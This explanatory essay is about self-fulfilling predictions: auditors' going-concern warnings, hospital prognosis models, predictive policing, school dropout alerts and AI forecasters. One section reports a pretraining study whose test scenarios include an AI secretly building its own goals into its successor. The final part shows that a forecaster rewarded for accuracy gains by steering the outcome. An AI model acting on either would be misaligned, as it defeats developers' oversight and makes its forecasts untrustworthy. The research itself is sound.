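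In this simplified version, U also has to represent everything in the public accounts, so the larger spreads are more believable here than they would be in a full analysis. Papakostas and colleagues used the public information to estimate the three shares for each kind of company. They used Bayesian additive regression trees, a machine-learning method that adds together many small decision trees, so they did not have to assume that risk rises in a straight line with debt or losses.

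### What the estimates mean

The results of the full analysis vary greatly with the assumed spread. The first three columns below come from Papakostas and colleagues, and the last is calculated from their figures and the counts.

| Spread of U | Average of the companies' risk ratios | Average added risk | Ratio of the average risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 10 points | 5 to 10 |
| 0.5 | 33.9 | 4.1 points | 2.6 to 4.5 |
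| 1 | 4.08 | 0.7 points | 1.3 to 1.4 |

The average ratio of 111 is much higher than the raw ratio of 15 because the researchers calculate a ratio for each company and then average the ratios. Very safe companies can dominate this average because their risk without a warning is close to zero. Suppose a warning raises one company's risk from 0.01% to 2% and another's from 10% to 20%. Their ratios are 200 and 2, which average 101, but their average risk only slightly more than doubles, from about 5% to 11%.

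The last column avoids this by comparing average risks. If auditors had warned nobody, the bankruptcy rate would have been at least 1.2%, because 240 of the 20,773 records ended in bankruptcy without a warning. If warnings never prevent bankruptcies, it would have been at most 2.5%, the rate that actually occurred. With a spread of 1, the lower limit rises to 1.8%. Warning every company would then have added 0.7 points, or about 145 bankruptcies, so the actual warnings can have caused at most that many of the 522 bankruptcies. Adding 0.7 points to a rate between 1.8% and 2.5% raises it by roughly a third. The same estimate can be described as "warnings quadruple the risk" or "warnings would add 0.7 points to the bankruptcy rate", but the second description is much less likely to mislead.

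The choice of measure also affects which companies seem most exposed. Suppose that a warning has the same strength for every company, adding 1 to the number inside Φ:

| Risk without a warning | Risk with a warning | Risk ratio | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 55 | 0.05 points |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 | 1.7 points |
| 2% | 14.6% | 7.3 | 12.6 points |
| 30% | 68.3% | 2.3 | 38.3 points |
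| 80% | 96.7% | 1.2 | 16.7 points |

The safest companies have the largest estimated ratio of bankruptcy risk with a warning to risk without one, but a warning adds the most risk for companies that could plausibly either survive or fail. This fits the way warnings work, because a company with plenty of cash can survive nervous lenders, and one that is almost certain to fail anyway can't become much more likely to fail. Added risk is the better guide to the harm that warnings do. The very large ratios for the safest companies rest mostly on extrapolation, since auditors almost never warn them.

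### How much do auditors know?

The answer depends heavily on the spread, which determines how much an auditor's news changes the estimated risk of bankruptcy. A company might have a 2% risk if its auditor had learned nothing unusual. About one company in six has news at least one standard deviation worse than normal. News exactly one standard deviation worse would raise the 2% risk to 2.5% with a spread of 0.1, to 6% with a spread of 0.5, and to about 15% with a spread of 1.

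The smallest spread is hard to believe. An auditor spends weeks at the company, reads its contracts and questions its managers about how they plan to pay its debts. If the worst sixth of discoveries typically moved the risk by only about half a point, this work would be nearly useless for judging whether the company will survive. That rules out the average ratio of 111 but doesn't help much in choosing between 0.5 and 1.

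The conventional version of this model, the bivariate probit, estimates the correlation from the data by assuming that public characteristics affect the risk linearly and that the hidden factors follow a bell curve. Papakostas and colleagues vary the spread instead because they are wary of estimates that depend on such assumptions, which usually lack a good justification. Their preprint still uses an estimated correlation of 0.42 as a guide to the spread, but it converts the correlation into a spread in two inconsistent ways.

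One conversion gives a spread of about 0.49, which nearly matches the middle row of their estimates, where the average ratio is near 34 and the added risk is about 4 points. The other gives a spread of about 0.85, which falls between the middle and bottom rows. Rough interpolation puts the average ratio there at about 8 and the added risk between 1 and 2 points.

The larger figure, 0.85, is correct for the model as the researchers define it. The correlation equals the spread squared divided by one plus the spread squared, so a correlation of 0.42 gives a spread of √(0.42/0.58), or 0.85. *SFPSA*, the software they released with the paper, uses this formula. A spread of 0.49 would give a correlation of only 0.19. The smaller figure may have come from multiplying 0.42 by 0.58 instead of dividing, since the square root of that product is 0.49. Anyone who cites the paper for a thirtyfold effect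 at the "estimated" level of private information is relying on the wrong conversion.

Papakostas and colleagues also compared their results with an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away an association. For the raw ratio of almost 15, the E-value is about 29. A hidden problem would have to be about 29 times as common among companies with a warning as among the rest, and also multiply the risk of bankruptcy by about 29. This is limited evidence that warnings cause bankruptcies, because much of the raw association comes from weak accounts, which are not hidden. Private information also varies by degree. In the simplified calculation above, a bell curve with a spread of 1.37 explained the whole gap, because companies at opposite ends of the curve differ in risk by far more than 29 to 1.

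### If some warnings rescue companies

Papakostas and colleagues conclude that there is evidence of an inducement effect under plausible assumptions about private information. They also assume that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely. Their statistical method therefore requires b₁ to be at least as large as b₀ for every company, and they argue that this constraint may make the estimates more accurate.

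With this constraint, the analysis cannot detect a rescue effect, however many rescues took place. It also tends to show harm where there is none. If warnings had no effect, sampling error would make them look slightly harmful for some kinds of company and slightly helpful for others, and the errors would roughly cancel out in the average. If the method turns every helpful estimate into zero and keeps the harmful ones, the average will be positive. A positive average is therefore weak evidence against the view that warnings have no effect, and no evidence against the view that they help as often as they harm.

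A going-concern warning could plausibly help rescue a company. Since March 2003, managers of listed companies in Japan have had to disclose substantial doubt about the company's survival in a note to the accounts, along with a plan for dealing with it. Saruyama and Xu (2019), in *Going Concern Notes, Downsizing, and Exit*, found that companies that published such a note cut their assets, debts and workforce more sharply than similarly distressed companies that did not. Managers had presumably been putting off many of these cuts.

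The Japanese companies that published a first note were still more likely to file for bankruptcy in the following year than other companies, and the survivors tended to stay unprofitable for a long time. Notes could nonetheless have rescued some companies. Managers know even more about their company than auditors do, so the companies with notes were probably in worse condition to begin with. Saruyama and Xu checked their results with statistical methods that estimate what would have happened without a note, but managers' private information is as much of a problem for those methods as auditors' private information is for the American studies. A note might also save some companies by forcing early cuts and push others into bankruptcy by alarming their banks, and an average over both groups would hide these effects even if they were large.

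### What a decisive test would need

Warnings probably cause some bankruptcies. Lenders charge more after a warning, and some loan contracts let them demand repayment, so it would be surprising if no company ever failed as a result. The number is much less certain. With a spread of 1, the limit is about 145 bankruptcies, roughly half of the 282 that followed a warning. The limit is looser with a smaller spread, and the net number could be zero with a larger spread or enough rescues. The British and Australian results and the recent predictive estimates fit a modest average effect, concentrated among borderline companies, better than a large one.

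To do better, researchers need warnings that vary for reasons unrelated to the company's health, which changes in the law can produce. *Third-Party Consequences of Changes in Managerial Fiduciary Duties* examines a 1991 court ruling that extended directors' duties towards creditors when a Delaware company was close to insolvency. After the ruling, near-insolvent Delaware companies received more warnings compared with other companies over the same period, apparently because their directors put less pressure on auditors to stay silent. More warnings also went to companies that then survived. This is mild evidence against a very strong inducement effect, because if warnings usually destroyed companies, few companies that received one would survive.

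However, the ruling is not a clean test, because directors with greater duties to creditors may take fewer risks or file for bankruptcy sooner whether or not the auditor issues a warning. Belgium's three-year auditor terms might provide a better test. If auditors issue fewer warnings in the third year because they fear losing the client, some companies that get into trouble that year would avoid a warning for a reason unrelated to their condition. Researchers could compare them with companies that got into similar trouble in the first or second year, but they would also have to account for how much an auditor learns about a client over the term.

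The most convincing design would record the auditors' private information. Before deciding whether to warn, each auditor would write down the probability that the company would fail after a clean report, and give the figure to a regulator in confidence. In borderline cases, a second partner, assigned by rota and not chosen by the company, would then decide. Because some partners are stricter than others, companies with the same recorded risk would receive different opinions by chance. Auditors would need legal protection, because a written estimate of 20% followed by a clean report would help anyone suing them.

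Even with this design, a small effect would be hard to detect. Suppose strict partners warn 60% of borderline companies and lenient partners 40%, and 15% of the lenient partners' companies fail. If a warning adds 30 percentage points to a company's risk of failure, the two groups' failure rates will differ by 6 points, and a study with about 640 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a warning adds 5 points, the rates will differ by only 1 point, and each group would need about 20,000 borderline companies for the same chance of detection, almost as many as the total number of firm-years in the American sample.

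## How AI risk predictions have changed outcomes in practice

A going-concern warning usually comes from a single official source, the company's auditor. It draws on the auditor's private information and can automatically trigger a loan covenant. Prediction systems in hospitals, police forces and schools share only some of these features. In a few cases, researchers have run experiments on these systems that nobody can run on auditors.

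The effect of a prediction depends on who responds to it. Doctors and police commanders act on predictions about other people. People may change their behaviour when they learn that a machine has made a prediction about them. Because language models learn from published text, a forecast about AI can affect AI systems later trained on it.

### Treatment that follows a forecast

Some hospitals use predictions to direct extra care to patients who are likely to do badly, while others use them to reserve scarce or burdensome care for patients who are likely to do well. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, gives an example of each. A prediction that a patient is likely to return soon after discharge is self-defeating if it leads staff to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well at home. A prediction that a patient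 has almost no chance of survival is self-fulfilling if staff respond by stopping life-saving treatment and the patient dies as a result.

People often judge such a model by its AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model's AUC can stay the same or even rise after a hospital adopts it, even when using the model causes patients to die.

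In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating the patients with the worst forecasts, who are those with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

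Here is a version with invented numbers, for 100 patients with each type of tumour:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had a good forecast and the share of patients who died who had a bad one. At first, both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. After the change, 60 of the 80 survivors (75%) had a good forecast and 80 of the 120 patients who died (67%) had a bad one. The AUC rises to 0.71, even though 20 more patients have died.

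A model's AUC can fall because doctors are using its predictions to prevent harm. Suppose a new model separates 100 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack from 100 with a 10% risk, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, and the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that stopped using the model because of the lower AUC would lose this benefit.

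Whether a rise in AUC is a good or bad sign therefore depends on who received treatment before and who receives it now:

| Who is treated under the model | Who was treated before | A higher AUC means |
|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do badly | Nobody | Harm |

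A lower AUC means the opposite in each row. Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC shows whether that group's results have moved closer to the other group's or further away. Most real hospitals are more complicated because they already treat some patients and not others. But in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They call any model "self-fulfilling" if its AUC does not fall, a looser definition than the one used for bankruptcies. The radiotherapy model fits both definitions, because patients with a bad forecast became more likely to die.

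Checking calibration, meaning whether the predicted percentages match what happens, would show that something had changed. The radiotherapy model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% of them now survive. A mismatch doesn't show whether the change helped patients, though. The researchers also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after adoption has made no difference to patients, because doctors either treat everyone as they did before or have changed a treatment that doesn't affect the outcome.

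Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Hospitals, unlike audit regulators, can run such a trial because doctors without the new model keep treating patients as before.

Some medical forecasts trigger decisions automatically, as loan covenants do. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The rule might exclude people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, which might then worsen their survival. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not notice, because it would no longer be using it on them. A sharp cut-off would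 at least let researchers compare patients just below it with patients just above it, which they cannot do in auditing.

### Withdrawing life support

The best medical evidence on self-fulfilling forecasts concerns doctors' judgement, not AI. Many people remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted, and most deaths in this group follow a decision to withdraw life support because recovery looks unlikely. Once life support is withdrawn, nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered.

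Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate what would have happened if treatment had continued. They studied 1,431 patients from one American centre who had died after withdrawal of treatment, organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts from an international group of 38 reviewed each patient's full case records and separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive. At least one expert put that chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, and all the experts reviewing the case did so in 15.9%.

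The 63.8% figure includes cases in which only the most optimistic of several reviewers saw a 1% chance. Of the patients, 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest, though doctors may have limited their treatment too. All reviewers saw at least a 5% chance in only 70 cases and at least a 10% chance in 18. Continued treatment would have saved two or three of the 227 patients in the 15.9% if each had a 1% chance, and about 11 if each had a 5% chance. The reviewers also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them too pessimistic.

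The timing of the decisions is more worrying, because a quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest. Among patients who recovered, half took more than 47 hours to wake up and a quarter took more than 91. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours, according to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injuries. The review also mentions patients who recovered well after staying on life support a little longer so that they could donate organs.

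A German study gives some reassurance about forecasts made later and from several tests. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A third of them had a good outcome a year later, but none of those with two or more bad test results within 14 days did. Single tests were less reliable. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well lacked the pupil and corneal reflexes, so a doctor relying on that sign alone would have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for about one in six of them.

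The rule made no errors, but it was tested on at most 33 recoveries, so its true error rate could still be up to about 9%. The study also left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early, the group most exposed to a self-fulfilling forecast. Goetze and colleagues found that 39 such patients had test results as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, or worse. This makes it less likely that many of the 39 could have recovered, but it doesn't rule out recovery for any individual patient.

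*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. Suppose doctors switch off a ventilator because of a forecast that the patient will die within the week, and the patient would have died that week anyway. The inducement effect on whether the patient dies that week is zero, but the death is still recorded as confirming the forecast. The same is true of a company that would have failed anyway but whose bank forces it into bankruptcy a few months early. A system trained on such records would learn from the results of past decisions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* predicts that this problem will grow as hospitals use AI more widely.

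Doctors, like auditors, have private information. But a medical record contains much of what the doctor knew, so the American researchers could give it to independent experts. Researchers could do something similar with auditors' working papers if accounting firms would release them.

A randomised trial of machine-made forecasts found a limited effect on treatment. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 20,506 cancer patients at nine clinics. An algorithm flagged patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within six months, and text messages reminded the clinics' doctors to discuss these patients' priorities with them. Such conversations took place at 13.5% of visits by flagged patients, up from 3.4%. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their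 last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Hospital deaths, hospice use and intensive care use did not change significantly.

The doctors also received weekly emails comparing them with their colleagues, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the pressure. Doctors also had more conversations with patients the algorithm had not flagged. The trial did not report whether patients' survival changed. It does show that a forecast of death can change treatment even when no rule forces doctors to act. The change in this case was probably welcome, because drugs given in the last two weeks of life rarely help.

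### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send officers. The officers then record the crimes they find, and those records go into the next prediction.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, Eastside and Westside, have equal amounts of crime, but the records show 60 crimes in Eastside and 40 in Westside because police used to patrol Eastside more. A prediction system divides 100 patrols in the same proportion. Half the patrols in each neighbourhood find a crime, which adds 30 crimes to Eastside's record and 20 to Westside's, for totals of 90 and 60. Eastside still has 60% of recorded crime, just as the system predicted, and allocating more patrols this way will never correct the error. If the police instead send every patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, Eastside's share rises to 73% after one round.

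*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. The police draw a ball to decide where to go, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime there. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than the other, it eventually receives almost all the patrols. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. The paper shows that the police could correct it by counting fewer of the crimes that patrols discover in heavily patrolled areas.

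*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared patrols directed by an algorithm with patrols directed by human analysts. The proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. This is evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more biased, but the analysts also worked from past crime records, so both methods may have sent police back to places where earlier patrols had produced more records. Two of the three researchers had helped found the company that sold the software.

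One proposed remedy is to base predictions only on crimes reported by victims, which don't depend on where officers are. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, using simulations based on survey data from Bogotá. Because victims report crimes at different rates in different districts, the simulated system sent too many patrols to some districts and too few to others.

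Unlike an auditor, a patrol algorithm has no private information, because researchers can examine the records it uses. But crime is harder to measure than bankruptcy. A bankruptcy goes on the public record whether or not an auditor predicted it, while many crimes are recorded only if an officer is there to see them. More patrols could even deter crime in Eastside while increasing the number of crimes recorded there. The forecast would then have helped reduce the crime it predicted, yet look accurate when checked against the records.

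### School warnings that changed little

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that estimated how likely pupils in grades six to nine were to drop out. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The state hoped to raise graduation rates and narrow large racial gaps in achievement, according to *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025).

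Warning a teacher that a pupil is at high risk of dropping out could make that outcome less likely if the teacher arranges extra help, or more likely if the teacher expects less of the pupil. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly ten years of data and found that the state's warning system accurately sorted pupils by their risk of dropping out. Because the system used cut-offs to label pupils, they could also compare pupils just above and just below a cut-off. The labels may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the data could not reliably rule out no effect.

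The lack of a clear effect is not surprising. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the department gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what the schools did. A school with no spare tutors could do little with a list of struggling pupils, and its teachers could probably have named many of them already. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* similarly finds, using a mathematical model, that expanding screening capacity usually does more good than improving predictions, except when the predictions explain almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

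Warnings can help when they come with a programme of action. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from 2017 that early-warning systems reduced chronic absence and course failures. Wisconsin's predictions came from an official statewide source, but nothing triggered a response to them, as a loan covenant can after an auditor's warning. The contrast suggests that an authoritative prediction has little effect if nobody has a reason, or the means, to respond.

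### Choosing differently because an AI has made a prediction

In all these cases, a decision-maker acts on a prediction about someone else. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested what happens without that decision-maker. They used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or Box B alone. Box A always held $1. An AI had supposedly predicted their choice beforehand, and Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted that they would take Box B alone. Otherwise, it was empty.

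The contents of Box B were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. But someone who believes the AI can foresee their choice may reason that people who take only Box B tend to find it full, and so give up the certain dollar. The predictions came from a script, not an AI, and contained no private information, so any effect on behaviour had to come from people's beliefs about them.

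Three of the four studies compared AI predictions with alternatives. The figures are the shares of participants, or of choices in the third study, that gave up the guaranteed benefit:

| Study | Participants | Without a prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, with a robot image or a random wheel | 200 | 26% | 41% | – |
| Boxes, with and without a chat or trial draws first | 601 | 15.3% | 42% to 45% | – |
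| Imagined job, phone and freelance decisions | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Across the two box studies, the odds of leaving the dollar behind were 3.39 times as high when an AI prediction, rather than a random device, determined what went into Box B. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. In the third study, which involved no real money, a human expert had a larger effect than the AI, so people seem to respond more to the predictor's apparent authority than to anything special about machines.

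The participants' explanations vary more than the paper's title suggests. Some said they gave up the dollar because the AI would foresee their choice. Others said they were trying to do the opposite of what it predicted, but anyone who takes only Box B after the AI has predicted "both" gets nothing. On average, participants in the AI groups thought its predictions would be right about 62% of the time. Even for someone who treats the choice as evidence about the box, leaving the dollar has a higher expected payoff only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. These studies establish the effect well but are less clear about the reasoning behind it.

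In the fourth study, 201 participants played the box game five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest it always predicted both boxes. The predictions' overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, even though the prediction for each participant never changed.

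All of the significant increase came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both". By the last round, about 69% of them were taking both boxes, while the accuracy in the other group was still about one-half. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Naito and Shirado say, but ordinary learning could explain it. People who were always predicted to take both boxes kept finding Box B empty, which gave them good reason to take the dollar as well. They might have done the same if a random device had left the box empty, but the fourth study had no such group for comparison.

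The other group's results are harder to explain by learning. Box B was always full, so these participants could have earned $4 instead of $3 by taking both boxes, but many still did not. Participants' belief in the AI's accuracy also stayed at about 58% throughout the study, although they could see when it was right or wrong. Someone looking only at the rising accuracy might have concluded that the AI was getting better at modeling the participants.

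Under the payoff rule, the AI's prediction alone determined whether the $3 was there. In ordinary life, a prediction rarely controls a reward so directly, and more than $4 is usually at stake. The studies are therefore better evidence that predictions can change people's choices than of how often this happens.

### Training text that predicts AI misbehaviour

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web. The collection includes research papers, news reports and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. If a model learns from such text how an AI assistant usually behaves, warnings about AI might make the model more likely to misbehave.

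Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). One version trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most text about AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about AI systems in risky situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

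The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of imagined situations, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. In one example, based on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the new system pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the current AI's goals. The invented documents covered the situations in the "matched" questions but not those in the "new" questions.

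| Text used in pretraining | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories about misbehaving AI raised the rate of harmful choices slightly, from 45% to 51%, on questions the documents had covered, and did not raise it on new questions. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the harmful one half the time. The increase might therefore reflect a weaker preference for good behaviour more than an attraction to bad behaviour.

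The model trained without most text about AI made many fewer harmful choices, which is better evidence that ordinary text does some damage. But the blocklist removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI and fiction about hostile machines. Published risk assessments must be a tiny share of that text, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from them.

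Adding examples of good behaviour had the largest effect. Many of these documents still discussed the danger by describing an AI that considered the harmful action and then chose the acceptable one. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it leaves warnings about AI available to the people who need them, so the study doesn't give researchers a reason to stop publishing them.

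Companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After a version of this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. But they found lasting harm when they added the bad examples in some other ways, so the order of training seems to matter.

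These models were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026 and answered single questions instead of carrying out long tasks. The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance between training runs. Chance could explain a gap of six points but is unlikely to explain one of 36.

This experiment has a great advantage over auditing. The researchers wrote the added text themselves, so no hidden knowledge about the model could explain both the "forecast" and the behaviour. The route from forecast to outcome also differs. If text about AI changes how models behave, it does so through the combined effect of a great many documents. No single source dominates, and no covenant turns one published warning into an action, so one more risk report would probably make no measurable difference.

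### How good AI forecasters have become

AI systems now rival the best human forecasters on questions about world events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025, they had led by 20 points.

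An AI system's accuracy in a forecasting tournament is weak evidence of how accurate it will be in use. Few people change their plans because of a tournament forecast, so the forecasts have little chance to affect the outcome. Once banks or hospitals act on the system's forecasts, it could do much worse, or seem to do much better.

It is harder to say how many decisions already depend on AI forecasts. Hospitals have used them in routine care, as in the cancer clinics, and the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026). A hurricane forecast may change how many people are in the storm's path, but it doesn't change the path. AI systems also help write about forecasts. Three language models drafted most of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND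 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

Some predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work come from models that extrapolate trends in computing power. Sarma and colleagues write that such models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. If investors read that powerful AI is close and therefore pay for more computing power, that AI may arrive sooner, but nobody has yet measured how much these forecasts move investment. Sarma and colleagues call for the models to be tested by institutions independent of the organisations whose future the models predict, much as auditors must be independent of the companies they audit.

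An AI forecaster could in some ways be easier to study than an auditor. Its operator can save everything that went into a forecast, including any documents the system looked up, and can run the same system again with one fact changed. The saved record would include the kind of private information that makes going-concern warnings so hard to assess. But an AI forecaster could have far more influence than any one auditor. A single model could answer questions about any company, bank or election, not just one accounting firm's clients, and thousands of lenders might consult it at the same time.

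## Why rewarding accuracy can reward causing the outcome

An auditor can be wrong by warning about a company that survives or by not warning about one that fails. In an appendix to their bankruptcy study, Papakostas and colleagues model an auditor who assigns a loss to each mistake and picks the opinion with the lower expected loss. The choice can depend on whether the auditor accounts for the warning's effect on the company.

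### An auditor who wants to be right

Suppose an auditor faces the same penalty for clearing a company that fails as for warning about one that survives. The company has a 30% chance of failing after a clean report and a 75% chance after a warning. A clean report will therefore be wrong 30% of the time and a warning 25% of the time, so an auditor who accounts for the warning's effect will warn. An auditor who ignores that effect assumes a 30% risk either way, expects a warning to be wrong 70% of the time, and issues a clean report.

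Across 100 such companies, the first auditor makes 25 mistakes and the second makes 30. The first auditor is more accurate, but 45 more of its companies go bankrupt, even though it may not want any of them to fail.

The general rule is short. Write b for the risk after a clean report, w for the risk after a warning, and k for the cost of a missed failure divided by the cost of a false alarm. An auditor who counts the effect warns if

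kb ≥ 1 − w,

and one who ignores it warns if kb ≥ 1 − b. With equal costs, the first auditor warns whenever b and w add up to at least 100%, while the second warns only if b is at least 50%. If a missed failure costs nine times as much as a false alarm, even the second auditor warns at a risk of 10%, so counting the effect changes the decision only for companies safer than that.

The same reasoning can stop an auditor from saving a company. Papakostas and colleagues assume that warnings never prevent bankruptcies, but the rule can also be applied when they do. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of failing after a clean report but only a 20% chance after a warning, because the warning would frighten its owners into putting in money. If false warnings and missed failures count as equally bad, an auditor who ignores this effect issues a warning. An auditor who accounts for it expects a warning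 to be wrong 80% of the time and a clean report to be wrong 60% of the time, and so issues the clean report. For every 100 such companies, that means 40 failures that warnings would have prevented.

Real auditors may not reason like this. Papakostas and colleagues note that counting a warning's effect leads to more warnings, which clients would resist. They also doubt that auditors do much to avoid causing bankruptcies, because missing a failure brings a much greater risk of lawsuits than a false alarm does. The company's fate also depends on negotiations with its lenders, which the auditor can't easily influence. They suggest using data on lawsuits to estimate the two costs separately.

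The experiment by Matsumura and colleagues also fits the model poorly. When warnings could be self-fulfilling, the auditors in their game issued fewer of them, but an auditor who cared only about avoiding mistakes would have issued more. One likely reason is that the model assumes an auditor loses nothing by issuing a correct warning, even if the client then fails and stops paying fees. An AI system rewarded only for accuracy has no fees to lose, so the model could describe such a system better than it describes an auditor.

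### How to grade a probability

Unlike a plain warning, a forecast of 30% can't be marked right or wrong, because it is compatible with either outcome. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters who cannot affect the outcome get their best average score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse on average.

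Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the true risk is 30%, an honest forecast scores 0.58 on average, but a forecast of 0% scores 0.70. Forecasters would do best by rounding every probability to 0% or 100%.

The quadratic rule prevents this by squaring the error. For a yes-or-no event, the version that Oesterheld and colleagues use comes to

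score = 1 − 2(y − p)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast earns 1 and a completely wrong one earns −1. With a true risk of 30%, forecasting 30% earns 0.58 on average, forecasting 50% earns 0.50 and forecasting 0% earns 0.40.

Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. With the same 30% risk, an honest forecast scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 50% scores −0.69. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, so this rule penalizes false certainty far more severely. With its sign reversed, this score is the standard measure of error in training language models.

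Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the quadratic penalty into two parts. If q is the true probability,

average score = 1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The first penalty is for inaccuracy and the second is for unpredictability. The second is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who can't affect q can reduce only the first penalty, and does so by reporting p = q. But if the forecast influences the outcome, q becomes f(p), and the forecaster can also reduce the second penalty by making the outcome more predictable. That reduction may outweigh the penalty for a small inaccuracy.

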